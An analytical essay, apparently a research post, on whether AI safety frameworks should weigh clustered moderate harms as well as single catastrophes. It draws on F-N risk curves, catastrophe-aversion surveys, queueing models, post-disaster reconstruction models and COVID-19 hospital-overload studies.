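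The better reply is that the argument applies only to permanent losses, and most of the thresholds are far below that level. Grey and Segerie separate existential risks from catastrophic ones, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Their examples of past catastrophes include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population. An event that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm but would not be a global catastrophe by their definition, and a $1 billion loss, which would meet California's threshold, would be smaller still.

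Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason for Anthropic to single out existential threats, but it doesn't explain why a framework should cover one recoverable disaster costing $300 billion and leave out many recoverable harms costing the same in total. Bostrom's reasoning also applies equally to sudden catastrophes and to harms that accumulate slowly, if slow accumulation can end in permanent collapse.

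A weaker version of the argument also applies to recoverable disasters. People can learn from a disaster that kills 5,000 people, but it is a terrible way to learn. OpenAI writes in a note to its Preparedness Framework that new kinds of severe harm may call for significant safeguards before any such harm has occurred. With moderate harms, a developer can more reasonably release a model, watch how people misuse it and improve the safeguards, if the early victims can recover.

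### Other institutions already deal with smaller harms

One argument for concentrating on catastrophes is that a safety framework should cover the harms that other institutions can't handle and leave the rest to them. Someone who loses money through a company's negligence can sue, banks refund some victims of fraud, and insurers charge more to firms with poor security. Regulators of medicines, cars and banks also know their industries better than an AI developer does. OpenAI similarly handles many lesser harms outside its framework.

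There is a sound economic reason to concentrate on single catastrophes. A company that does $5 million of damage can usually pay for it, so the prospect of a lawsuit encourages it to take care. A company worth $50 billion that does $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of the bill, so the threat of a lawsuit is much too weak and some other form of pressure has to replace it.

Insurers have trouble with extreme losses too. They can price car insurance from millions of past claims, but they have no claims from an event that has never happened. According to PreventionWeb, governments usually do best to reduce frequent losses and bear what remains, and to insure against rare, severe ones. But insurance has a limit, beyond which a government has to pass the risk to capital markets or bear it alone. The Christchurch earthquakes and flooding in Thailand made insurers reconsider how they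 price such risks.

The argument for leaving smaller harms to other institutions is weaker in countries where those institutions exist but don't do the job. PreventionWeb reports that most rich countries have greatly reduced their losses from frequent disasters through regulation and investment. But in low- and middle-income countries, deaths and losses from small disasters appear to be rising. Insurance doesn't cover these losses, and the poor households and small businesses that suffer them often have to absorb them alone.

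AI-enabled fraud is hard to address through the courts, even in a rich country. A victim who loses $2,000 has little reason to pay a lawyer. She probably can't show which model wrote the message that fooled her, and the fraudster may live abroad. If no court can connect the loss to a developer, the developer has no legal reason to prevent the next one. A patient harmed by a hospital's faulty diagnostic tool is much better placed, because she knows whom to sue and her loss is large enough to justify a lawsuit.

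Ordinary institutions also have limited capacity to respond. A fraud office's ability to investigate 500 cases a month may justify leaving fraud out of a safety framework when 400 cases arrive each month, but not when 4,000 do.

### A high bar is easier to enforce

OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". This is a practical argument about how companies work. A framework can require a company to delay a profitable product or stop developing it. If every kind of harm could trigger these measures, staff might spend most of their time on common problems, and executives would have more reason to look for exceptions. With only a few triggers, the company can prepare for each one, and outsiders can more easily check whether it kept its commitments.

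A single very large event is also easier to recognise than an accumulation of smaller harms. Few people would dispute that an attack with 5,000 deaths was severe. To decide whether fraud had become severe, a company would have to choose a period, add up losses from many countries, and estimate how much of the total would have occurred without AI. The company could make each of these choices in a way that favours the answer it wants.

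However, a high threshold is not necessarily a clear one. Anthropic's "fundamental destabilization of global systems" is very high, but two honest people could easily disagree about whether an event had reached it. EM-DAT, an international disaster database, has a low but clear threshold. It includes events that killed at least ten people or affected at least 100.

Legislators have already shown that a much lower threshold is workable. OpenAI applies its governance framework, which uses thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion, alongside the Preparedness Framework, so its staff evidently think a company can administer a threshold below hundreds of billions of dollars.

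The claim about measurement is also weaker when a company has to act before the harm occurs. A catastrophe is easy to recognise afterwards, but its probability is very hard to estimate in advance. Moderate harms are laborious to add up, but analysts can use past losses to estimate future ones. For this reason, PreventionWeb regards historical records as a valid basis for studying extensive risk.

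High thresholds can also leave some harm uncounted. Countries report on average 39% more disaster deaths to the UN than EM-DAT records. UNDRR attributes the gap to differences in method, including EM-DAT's entry rules, which exclude many small and medium-sized disasters. A developer that investigated only potential catastrophes could similarly underestimate the total harm. That is a good reason to record smaller harms, though a developer could do so without halting development because of them.

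### How regulators weigh one large accident against many small ones

Regulators of dams, chemical plants and nuclear reactors faced a similar choice decades before AI developers did. One of their tools is the F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Both axes are logarithmic, so a power law appears as a straight line. For a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the line has a slope of −a.

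A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and require a plant's curve to stay below it. If the limit has a slope of −1, an accident ten times larger must be ten times rarer. Along that line, accidents that kill 10 to 100 people contribute as much to the expected death toll as accidents that kill 100 to 1,000. If the slope is −2, an accident ten times larger must be a hundred times rarer, so the regulator demands extra protection against large accidents.

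Regulators have chosen different slopes:

- For chemical plants and similar sites, the Netherlands adopted a guideline with a slope of −2. Accidents that kill ten or more people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years at a given site, and accidents that kill 100 or more no more than once in 10 million years.
- Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people was intolerable if its yearly chance exceeded one in 5,000. Analysts often extend this single point into a line with a slope of −1.
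- For dams, the US Bureau of Reclamation multiplies the yearly chance of failure by the likely number of deaths and compares the result with a guideline of 0.001. This also gives a slope of −1: one in 10,000 for a failure that would kill ten people, and one in 100,000 for a failure that would kill 100.

The safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986 instead compare the risk to an average person living near a reactor with the other risks in that person's life. The reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the person's risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. These goals give no extra weight to deaths that happen together.

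At 50 deaths, the Dutch line allows about one accident in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the British figure marks the outer limit of what is tolerable, and operators must reduce the risk further where that is reasonably practicable. Still, two neighbouring countries with long experience of chemical plants set different limits for large accidents.

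### Do people want extra weight on large accidents?

A regulator who chooses a slope steeper than −1 may be assuming that society finds 100 deaths in one accident worse than 100 separate deaths. Some analysts tried to express this by giving an accident with N deaths a social cost of N^α. If α is 1, an accident that kills 100 people counts the same as 100 separate deaths, but if α is 1.5, it counts as much as 1,000.

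Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued against using any formula that bases social cost on the number of deaths alone. They found too little evidence for such formulas, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. A train crash that kills forty people may change little if everyone understands what went wrong. A small leak at a new type of reactor may alarm a whole country, even if nobody dies, because it suggests that the experts don't understand the reactor.

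AI developers seem to react similarly. OpenAI slowed training partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, although the damage was far below the company's threshold for severe harm.

Later researchers tested directly whether people want large accidents to be given extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed experiments in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. They define one risk as more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths but the first has a wider spread of outcomes. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the narrower spread. Of the 19 results they list, three show catastrophe aversion, three are mixed, and 13 show the opposite preference.

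In one of the surveys, about the London Underground, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% said yes, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% preferred preventing large accidents. In a Swedish survey about traffic, the public also gave priority to frequent accidents that each kill one person, but public administrators were evenly divided.

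Results differed for some groups and hazards. A study of 22 senior French officials found strong catastrophe aversion, but they were responsible for local safety and may have had their own positions in mind. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion to nuclear accidents, which people tend to dread. For road accidents, Rheinberger estimated the exponent that the earlier analysts called α at 0.84, so a crash that killed five people would count as slightly less than four separate deaths.

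Small changes in the question can also reverse the answer. In the 1982 study *Equity and Public Risk*, 100 of 118 subjects showed catastrophe aversion by preferring the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 to each member having an independent one-in-100 chance of dying. When other researchers repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 subjects chose the independent risks.

The best-known example is a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless officials act. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the psychologists described the results as lives saved, 72% of subjects chose the certain option, but when they described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. A regulator who wanted to base an F-N line on the public's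 preference would first have to decide which wording measures that preference.

In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked subjects what people ought to do instead of what they would prefer. In one case, a ship's captain could save 45 of 50 stranded people for certain, or take a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving none. Subjects could say that morality required the certain rescue, required the gamble, or allowed either. The least popular answer was that it required the certain rescue. But about half of the subjects failed an attention check, leaving 201 usable responses, and Yeo treats the results as provisional.

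People may behave differently once a disaster has happened. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) reports seven experiments with 841 participants in a simulated world. A single large disaster made participants more likely to leave the affected region than repeated small ones did, although the overall risk was the same. So large disasters can provoke a stronger reaction even if people wouldn't spend more of a safety budget on preventing them.

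None of this settles what AI developers should do about extinction. Most of the choices in Rheinberger and Treich's review involved fewer than 1,000 people, and all of them were hypothetical. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with 200 certain deaths, which have the same expected toll. He would give priority to the first danger, because losing two-thirds of the US population would be much worse than a million separate losses of 200 people. That is reasonable, since a country can carry on after losing 200 people. But his argument is about whether a society can survive the loss, so it gives little reason to put extra weight on an accident that kills 60 people.

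F-N curves have an advantage over the single-incident test in California's law, because a regulator can use them to limit how often accidents of each size happen. A chemical plant that killed one worker a month would break the limit, no matter how well its owners had protected it against explosions. But the limits usually apply to one site at a time, so ten plants that each just meet the limit could together have ten times as many accidents as one plant is allowed.

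An F-N curve also counts each accident separately and averages their frequency over years. Analysts could draw a similar curve for cyberattacks, using financial losses instead of deaths. The two hundred attacks in the invented case would produce the same curve whether they came in one week or over a whole year, but victims would have to wait for help only if the attacks came in the same week.

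## When do many moderate harms cost more than their sum?

Victims can suffer further harm while they wait for help, so the total harm in a busy week depends partly on how long they wait. Queueing theory, the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines, gives a way to calculate that time.

### How delay grows with load

The simplest model has one response team. Cases arrive independently and at random, at an average rate of r a week. The team takes them in order and can close m a week on average, though some take much longer than others. As long as r is below m, the mean time from a case's arrival to its resolution is:

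1/(m − r) weeks

For a team that can close ten cases a week, this gives:

| Cases arriving per week | Load | Mean time to resolution | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 10 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 9 to 9.5 cases a week adds more delay than going from 5 to 9, because the team can't save its idle hours for later. If ten extra cases turn up by chance, a team with a load of 50% can clear five of them a week and finishes in about two weeks, while a team at 95% can clear only half a case a week and needs about twenty weeks.

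A yearly average can hide these delays. Suppose forty cases arrive in each of two consecutive weeks and five in each of the other fifty. The average is about 6.3 a week, and the formula gives a mean time of about two days. But by the end of the two busy weeks, 80 cases have arrived and the team has closed 20. A victim who calls then waits about six weeks, and the backlog takes twelve weeks to clear. Almost a quarter of the year's cases arrive during those two weeks, so long waits aren't rare for victims.

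Delay also depends on how irregular the arrivals are. With a single team, the mean wait before work starts is approximately:

(ρ/(1 − ρ)) × ((a² + s²)/2) × t

Here ρ is the load and t is the average time the team spends on a case. The gaps between arrivals vary by a, and the time per case varies by s, each measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the simplest queue, both are 1. If a doubles to 2 and s stays at 1, the wait becomes two and a half times as long. At a load of 90%, the wait rises from 0.9 weeks to about 2.25, even though no more cases arrive and the team works just as fast.

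That approximation treats the gaps as independent, but one attack often makes another more likely, for instance when a gang reuses a method that worked. Mathematicians model such arrivals with a Hawkes process, in which each arrival raises the chance of more for a while. *Perfect Sampling of Hawkes Processes and Queues with Hawkes Arrivals* (Chen, 2020) simulates a queue with an average of two arrivals per unit of time and capacity for three. Independent arrivals would give a mean wait of about 0.67 units of time. The mean wait was 0.93 when each arrival directly triggered 0.3 more on average, and 3.44 when it triggered 0.7 more. The average load was two-thirds of capacity in all three cases, a level that would look safe in an annual report.

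An insurer faces this problem when many customers need help with cyberattacks at once. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) assumes, for illustration, that an insurer can assist five policyholders a day. In 10,000 simulations of a ten-day period, attacks exceeded that capacity more often when nobody intervened to slow them.

### A hundred incidents and one catastrophe

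Long waits matter only if they increase the harm. Suppose that each of 100 incidents does 1 unit of harm if responders handle it promptly and 3 units if they don't, and that responders can handle 20 incidents per period. If the incidents are spread evenly over five periods, responders handle them all promptly, and the total harm is 100 units. If all 100 happen in the same period, 20 do 1 unit of harm each and 80 do 3 units each, for a total of 260.

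Now compare these totals with the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 100,000 units:

| Risk | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 100 incidents over five periods | 100 |
| 0.2% chance of the catastrophe | 200 |
| 100 incidents at once | 260 |
| 1% chance of the catastrophe | 1,000 |

A planner who ranks risks by expected harm would put a 0.2% chance of the catastrophe above the incidents if the incidents were spread out, but below them if they happened together. The planner would put a 1% chance of the catastrophe above the incidents in both cases.

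So overload can reverse a ranking, but in this example it does so only if the catastrophe's probability lies between 0.1% and 0.26%. In general, if N incidents arrive at once, responders can handle C of them, and an unhandled incident costs k times as much as a handled one, the total is:

C + k(N − C)

The total harm can never exceed kN, so with k equal to 3, the hundred incidents could do at most 300 units of harm, even with no responders. Careful people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can easily differ by a factor of ten or more. An argument about which risk is larger will therefore usually depend much more on that probability than on whether the smaller harms happen at the same time.

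The multiple can be large, though. A patient who is bleeding badly may lose a few days of work if a surgeon is available but die if none is. If each unhandled incident did 20 units of harm instead of 3, the hundred simultaneous incidents would do 1,620 and outrank even the 1% chance. The size of k differs from one kind of harm to another, and hospital and disaster records are a better guide to it than theory.

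In the invented week of two hundred attacks, the sixty teams keep the cost of sixty attacks to the usual $15 million each, or $900 million in all. If the other 140 attacks cost three times as much, or $45 million each, they add $6.3 billion. The total is then $7.2 billion instead of $3 billion. That increase is serious for the country, but the total is still far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions.

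The example also shows why surge capacity is hard to value in advance. Being able to handle one more incident per period saves 2 units when all 100 incidents arrive together and nothing when they are spread out. A finance ministry that looked only at ordinary years would reasonably conclude that it was paying for idle staff.

### When overload reduces capacity

The limit of kN assumes that responders are as capable after the rush as before it. Suppose exhausted staff resign, and capacity falls from 20 incidents per period to 15. If 20 incidents then arrive in every later period, 15 cause 1 unit of harm each and five cause 3 units each, for a total of 30 per period instead of 20. The original rush caused 160 units more than the sum of its incidents, and the lost capacity adds another 160 after 16 periods. The total now depends on how long it takes to hire and train replacements, and no fixed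 multiple of N limits it.

*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) presents a mathematical model of this kind of feedback, based on case studies of accidents. One was the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people after a series of minor interruptions to the crew's routine. In the model, people deal with a stream of familiar problems, and unsolved ones pile up and cause stress. A little stress makes people work faster, but beyond a certain point it makes them slower and less accurate, so the pile grows and causes more stress.

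In one of Rudolph and Repenning's simulations, problems arrived at twice the normal rate for a minute, and the team caught up and returned to normal. In another, the rate rose by 120% for a minute, and the team never recovered. At a normal rate of ten problems a minute, the first surge added ten problems and the second added twelve. Random variation could also cause a collapse. When the researchers doubled the standard deviation of the arrival rate without changing its average, a team that had coped for an hour could no longer recover.

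A tipping point like this requires only that unsolved problems accumulate until they slow people down. Spare capacity increases the surge needed to reach the tipping point but doesn't remove it. The weak part of the model is the relationship between stress and performance, which psychologists have long disputed. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for emergencies that last minutes or hours. It's much less certain that a national health system would respond to stress the way a cockpit crew does.

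### The reconstruction model

A better-known model applies a limit on capacity to a whole economy. Hallegatte and Hourcade (2006), in *Why economic dynamics matter in assessing climate change damages*, wanted to know how much output a country loses after storms and floods. They set their model to match the 15 countries of the European Union in 2001, and made four main assumptions:

1. A disaster destroys good and bad equipment alike, so a 1% loss of capital cuts output by 1%. In a standard growth model, the cut is smaller because the least productive capital effectively disappears first.
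2. People rebuild what they have lost before they invest in anything new.
3. Rebuilding can take up only a fixed share of total investment, however much money is available.
4. Wages, prices and employment adjust slowly, so a shock can also cause unemployment.

The third assumption sets the economy's response capacity. Each year, reconstruction spending equals the cost of the remaining damage or f × I, whichever is smaller, where I is total investment and f is the share that can go to rebuilding. Hallegatte and Hourcade's best guess for f was 5%, which allows rebuilding worth about 1% of GDP a year. They chose this low limit because skilled workers are scarce after a disaster and funds arrive slowly. After the French storms of 1999, there weren't enough roofers, and repairs took several years. Germany took more than three years to spend €10 billion on rebuilding after its 2002 floods, although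 that was a small part of its annual investment.

They then divided the total loss of output by the direct cost of the damage:

| Direct cost of one disaster | No limit on rebuilding | f = 5% | f = 3% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% of GDP | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| 1.25% of GDP | 0.83 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.75 |
| 2.5% of GDP | 0.83 | 1.19 | 1.44 | 2.66 |
| 5% of GDP | 0.85 | 1.57 | 2.06 | 4.41 |

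Large disasters cost disproportionately more when there is a limit on rebuilding, especially where f is low. Without a limit, the ratio hardly changes with the size of the disaster.

By the same figures, disasters cost more when they strike together. At the best-guess limit, a disaster that does damage worth 0.25% of GDP costs about 0.22% of GDP in lost output. Twenty of them, with full recovery after each, cost about 4.4%. But the model has a single stock of capital, so twenty in the same month are equivalent to one disaster that does damage worth 5% of GDP. That costs 7.9%, about 1.8 times as much as twenty separate disasters. If f is only 1%, the twenty cost more than four times as much together as they do separately.

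Those multiples are bounded, but Hallegatte and Hourcade found a sharper effect when they simulated a long series of random disasters. At the rate of recent decades, direct damage averaged about 0.05% of GDP a year and lost output was about the same, so the limit on rebuilding made almost no difference. They then multiplied both the frequency of disasters and their average cost by up to six. In a conventional growth model, the loss rose smoothly to about 2% of GDP, but in their model it stayed moderate up to a threshold, which depended on f, and then rose steeply. The final version of *Why economic dynamics matter in assessing climate change damages*, which they published with Patrice Dumas in 2007, has the same threshold.

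The threshold is much like the one in the queue, with r as the average damage per year and m as the amount people can rebuild in a year. If f is 5%, m is about 1% of GDP. When disasters are four times as frequent and four times as costly, average damage is about 0.8% of GDP a year, and people can just about keep up. When they are five times as frequent and five times as costly, average damage is about 1.25%, which is more than people can rebuild. Because disasters don't arrive evenly, the economy may get into difficulty before average damage reaches the threshold.

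Beyond the threshold, the country is always rebuilding and has less left to invest in new capital. It also produces less, so it has less to invest overall, including in reconstruction. Hallegatte and Hourcade suggest this may help explain why some poor countries stay poor. They mention Guatemala, which had a three-year drought between Hurricane Mitch in 1998 and Hurricane Michelle in 2001.

The evidence for the model is thin. Hallegatte and Hourcade checked it against one event, the 1999 Marmara earthquake in Turkey, and found that a 5% limit on repair fitted best. With that limit, the model gave a fall in output of about 0.6% in the first year, within the World Bank's range of 0.6% to 1%. But it gave extra growth of only 0.2% in the second year, when the World Bank expected about 1%. The model also leaves out government and foreign trade, which can both speed up a recovery. Hallegatte and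 Hourcade call their results tentative. The model is most useful for showing that a limit on repair is enough to create a threshold, but its percentages don't carry over to cyberattacks.

### Later models and regional data

Another economic model has a higher threshold. In *When does a disaster become a systemic event* (2018), growth recovers after simulated floods because people spend on rebuilding. This boost grows with the damage until a flood destroys about 3% to 4% of the country's capital. Beyond that, the economy can no longer recover, and the paper calls the disaster systemic.

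The boost doesn't mean that people are better off after a flood. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) explains that GDP includes the work of repairing a house but doesn't subtract the value of what the flood destroyed. A country can report healthy growth while its people are working hard just to replace what they lost.

*Better insurance could effectively mitigate the increase in economic growth losses* (Otto, Kuhla and colleagues, 2023) used a similar limit on rebuilding to study hurricanes in the United States. In its model, restoring production capacity took more than five months after Hurricane Andrew or Hurricane Sandy, and more than a year and a half after Katrina. The economy may not have fully recovered from Katrina (2005) by the time Sandy struck in 2012.

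Otto and colleagues also varied how evenly the damage was divided among storms, while keeping total damage and the number of storms the same. When the storms were nearly equal in size, they reduced annual growth by 0.0238 percentage points. When a few giant storms did most of the damage, the reduction was 0.0275 points, about 16% more. Without a limit on rebuilding, the difference almost disappeared.

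This result partly supports the frameworks' focus on single large events. A limit on repair makes damage worse when it is concentrated in time, and one enormous storm is the most concentrated case. Overload is a reason to worry more about two hundred attacks in a week than about the same attacks spread over a year, but not to worry more about them than about a single attack that does the same damage and needs the same responders.

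Data from real disasters fit this picture but don't prove it. *The macroeconomic implications of extreme weather events* (Costa and Hooley, 2025) compared regions of rich countries after extreme weather between 2000 and 2018. In its early estimates, severe disasters cut a region's GDP by up to 1.6% and moderate ones by about 0.5%. But the paper measured severity by the share of the population killed or affected, so the threefold gap doesn't show whether economic losses grew faster than the physical damage.

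The finished version of *The macroeconomic implications of extreme weather events* estimates the loss from the most severe events at 2.2%, falling to about 1.7% after five years. A severe disaster within 100 kilometres cost a region a further 0.5%. Richer regions, and those whose governments had more room to borrow and spend, recovered better. This fits the idea that the capacity to repair damage matters, although rich regions differ from poor ones in many other ways.

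### When harms do not exceed their sum

Many harms that arrive together cost no more than they would have cost separately, most obviously when the economy has spare capacity. In the reconstruction model, ordinary European storms used only about a twentieth of the economy's capacity to rebuild, so the limit hardly mattered. Spare capacity also changes with the state of the economy. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* notes that losing machinery or workers matters less in a recession, when others are idle, than in a boom, when replacements are hard to find.

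Harms also stay close to their sum if delay does little damage. Suppose the hundred incidents arrive at once, responders clear 20 per period, and each period of waiting adds only 0.1 units to the harm from an incident. The total is then 120 instead of 260. The harm from delay can vary even among victims of the same crime. A bank refund that arrives two weeks late usually does little harm to a fraud victim with savings, but it can do more to one who needs the money for rent on Friday.

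Harms that need different responders don't draw on the same capacity. Fraud investigators don't treat patients, so a wave of fraud won't lengthen the queue in an emergency ward. Comparing the total of all AI-related harms with a country's whole response capacity therefore overstates the danger of overload.

Specialised teams of responders prevent a surge in one kind of case from delaying help for victims of another, but they can't help each other when only one team is busy, so cases can take longer to resolve. If two teams can each close ten cases a week and each receives nine, the mean time to resolution is one week. If they merge into a single team that can close 20 and receives 18, the mean falls to half a week.

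Finally, capacity may grow with demand. If capacity always exceeds arrivals by five cases a week, the mean time to resolution in the simplest queue is 0.2 weeks, whether five or five hundred cases arrive each week. Insurance has a similar effect in Otto and colleagues' model, because payouts let people exceed the usual limit on rebuilding. At the strictest limit, hurricanes reduced annual growth by 0.048 percentage points with no insurance, 0.025 points when insurance covered half the losses, and 0.0045 points when it covered them all. Insurance therefore cut the loss in growth by about half in the second case and about nine-tenths in the third, far more than the 16% difference between even and uneven storms.

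Capacity can grow even faster with software. If a gang attacks two hundred hospitals through the same flaw, the first team to find a reliable fix can send it to the others within hours, and the later attacks may do less harm than they would have alone. But a fix doesn't restore deleted records or reopen an operating theatre. That work takes trained people, and a country can't train many more of them in a week.

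## What happens to people when responders are overloaded?

The harm from overload depends on how much worse a case becomes when responders can't handle it properly. Hospitals have the best measurements of this, because they record both how busy they are and which patients die.

### How a hospital stretches

*Critical Resources for Hospital Surge Capacity* describes three levels of hospital capacity that Hick and colleagues proposed in 2009. As pressure grows, a hospital moves from conventional to contingency and then to crisis capacity. At the contingency level, it might turn a recovery room into an intensive care ward and bring in nurses from other departments. At the crisis level, staff stop aiming for the best outcome for each patient and attend to the immediate needs of a larger group.

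Space is often easier to add than staff. In US veterans' hospitals, even the number of available intensive care beds depends on staffing.

The same event can strain hospitals to different degrees. *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care* examined four hospitals that treated casualties from one explosion and rated the difficulty of responding as extreme, high, moderate and low. One hospital can therefore be overloaded while another nearby has room, and moving patients may then help more than adding beds.

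### Deaths in crowded hospitals

In *Association between caseload surge and COVID-19 survival in 558 U.S. hospitals*, Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied 144,116 adults admitted to hospital with COVID-19 between March and August 2020. They gave each hospital a monthly surge score based on its COVID-19 caseload, weighted by severity, relative to its number of beds before the pandemic. They ranked these scores and compared the odds of death in crowded months with the odds in the less crowded half, adjusting for differences between patients. They counted discharge to a hospice as a death.

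| Position on the surge index | Odds of death, relative to the less crowded half |
|---|---|
| 50th to 75th percentile | 1.11 |
| 75th to 90th | 1.24 |
| 90th to 95th | 1.42 |
| 95th to 99th | 1.59 |
| Above the 99th | 2.00 |

The odds of death rose gradually and were already 11% higher just above the middle of the ranking. Doubling the odds less than doubles the risk. If 15% of patients would die in an uncrowded hospital, doubling the odds raises that to about 26%, or 1.7 times as many. The example of a hundred incidents was more pessimistic than these figures, because it was based on an unhandled case doing three times as much harm as a handled one.

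Kadri and colleagues estimate that crowding may account for 5,868 of the 25,344 deaths, or 23.2%. If crowding did cause all 5,868, the death toll was about 30% higher than it would have been if the same patients had been treated in uncrowded hospitals. Given the statistical uncertainty, the increase could be from about 16% to 48%. This is close to a direct measurement of how much more damage harms can do when they happen at once than when they happen separately.

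The main doubt is that patients in crowded months may have been sicker in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates* gives this doubt some support. Among more than 7,000 patients of a Los Angeles health system, those seen during the winter surge of 2020–21 had a higher risk of death but also appeared more ill when staff first saw them. But Kadri and colleagues found a stronger link between crowding and death in June to August than in March to May, even though doctors had better treatments by then, so the link doesn't just reflect the confusion of the first weeks.

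A later study of 620 US hospitals found much the same during the Delta wave of 2021, attributing about 7,375 deaths to strain, according to ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave may have resulted from hospital strain* (2024). The effect did not differ between hospitals that could oxygenate blood outside the body and small ones with a single intensive care unit. 2 Minute Medicine's *COVID-19 caseload stress associated with increased mortality across U.S. hospitals* adds that mortality again rose gradually with crowding, with no clear point at which it jumped. The researchers didn't know which patients had been vaccinated, which could have skewed the result if crowded hospitals served areas with lower vaccination rates.

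### Is there a threshold in intensive care?

Intensive care looks more like a system with a breaking point. In *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates*, Bravata, Perkins and colleagues (2021) studied 8,516 COVID-19 patients in 88 US veterans' hospitals between March and August 2020. They defined the load during each patient's stay as the average number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care divided by the hospital's number of intensive care beds before the pandemic.

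The study compared intensive care patients at higher loads with those at a load of 25% or less. The adjusted hazard of death, roughly the risk of dying at any given moment, was 10% higher at loads of 25% to 50%, 15% higher at 50% to 75%, 67% higher at 75% to 100%, and 135% higher when COVID-19 patients outnumbered the original beds.

A threshold near 75% fits these numbers, but so does a steady rise. Only 100 intensive care patients were in the second-highest group and 35 in the highest, so the estimates are very imprecise. The 67% increase could plausibly be as low as 8% or as high as 160%. Of the 310 patients in the whole study treated at loads above 75%, 304 tested positive in March or April 2020, when doctors were still learning how to treat the disease. Bravata and colleagues adjusted for the month, but they had almost no heavily loaded hospitals from later months to compare.

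Their second measure is more convincing. It compares each hospital's number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care with its own peak, which partly avoids the problem that hospitals had added unknown numbers of beds. When the number was above 75% of the peak, these patients' hazard of death was 94% higher than when it was at or below 25%. The result held both early and late in the study. There was no consistent pattern among patients on general wards. Bravata and colleagues had no data on staffing, and no evidence that anyone who needed intensive care went without it. If strain killed people in these hospitals, it may have done so by worsening the care of patients who had a bed.

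*Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) compared the share of intensive care beds in use with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for the period. The study came from the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which also monitors essential services such as health care. Based on data from July 2020 to July 2021, its model predicted 12,000 additional excess deaths nationwide two weeks after bed use reached 75%, and 80,000 when bed use exceeded 100%.

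This is weaker evidence of overload than it appears, because excess deaths include deaths from COVID-19 itself. Intensive care units fill up when many people are infected, and some of those people will die within weeks even with perfect care. French and colleagues acknowledge that full beds are a marker of wider problems and not a direct cause of the deaths. The steepening curve is also partly due to their method, a negative binomial regression. In its usual form, it assumes that each extra percentage point of bed use raises deaths by the same proportion, so the curve would bend upwards even if hospitals had no breaking point.

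The timing of deaths in California suggests that undiagnosed infections explain part of the excess. *Excess natural-cause deaths in California by cause and setting* found that excess deaths outside hospitals tended to come two to three weeks before reported COVID-19 deaths. If people had been dying mainly because hospitals were full, the extra deaths should have come at the peak or after it. The paper therefore attributes most of the gap between excess deaths and reported COVID-19 deaths to undiagnosed infections, though it doesn't rule out hospital strain.

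### Patients with other illnesses

Overload matters more if an emergency also harms people not involved in it. The evidence is mixed. *Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality* looked at major surgery in the United States during the first wave. The odds of death rose 38% more in hospitals with a very high COVID-19 burden than in hospitals with a low burden. The figure was 59% for urgent operations, but there was no clear change for planned ones. This makes sense if surgeons could postpone planned operations until they had enough staff but had to do urgent ones anyway.

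*Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* covers 235 Canadian hospitals in Alberta and Ontario that admitted COVID-19 patients. As these hospitals became busier, the 30-day death rate for patients with any of five other conditions didn't change significantly. But COVID-19 patients' odds of death rose with the surge, so the hospitals seem to have protected only some of their patients.

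*Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes* analysed 415,584 admissions to 144 Austrian intensive care units between 2013 and 2022. Patients in units above 100% of capacity had no significantly higher hazard of death than patients in units at 76% to 100%. Patients in units below 75% did slightly worse, possibly because staff there got less practice. But in 2020 to 2022, the hazard above 100% was 18% higher. A pandemic can produce the same occupancy figure as an ordinary busy week, but it lasts for months and also makes staff ill.

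These studies leave out people who never reached a hospital. Between March and May 2020, US emergency visits fell by 23% for heart attacks and 20% for strokes, according to figures that French and colleagues cite. Those absences freed staff and beds, which may have helped the patients who did arrive. Some who stayed at home presumably died there, and a study of hospital patients would not count those deaths as harm from the surge.

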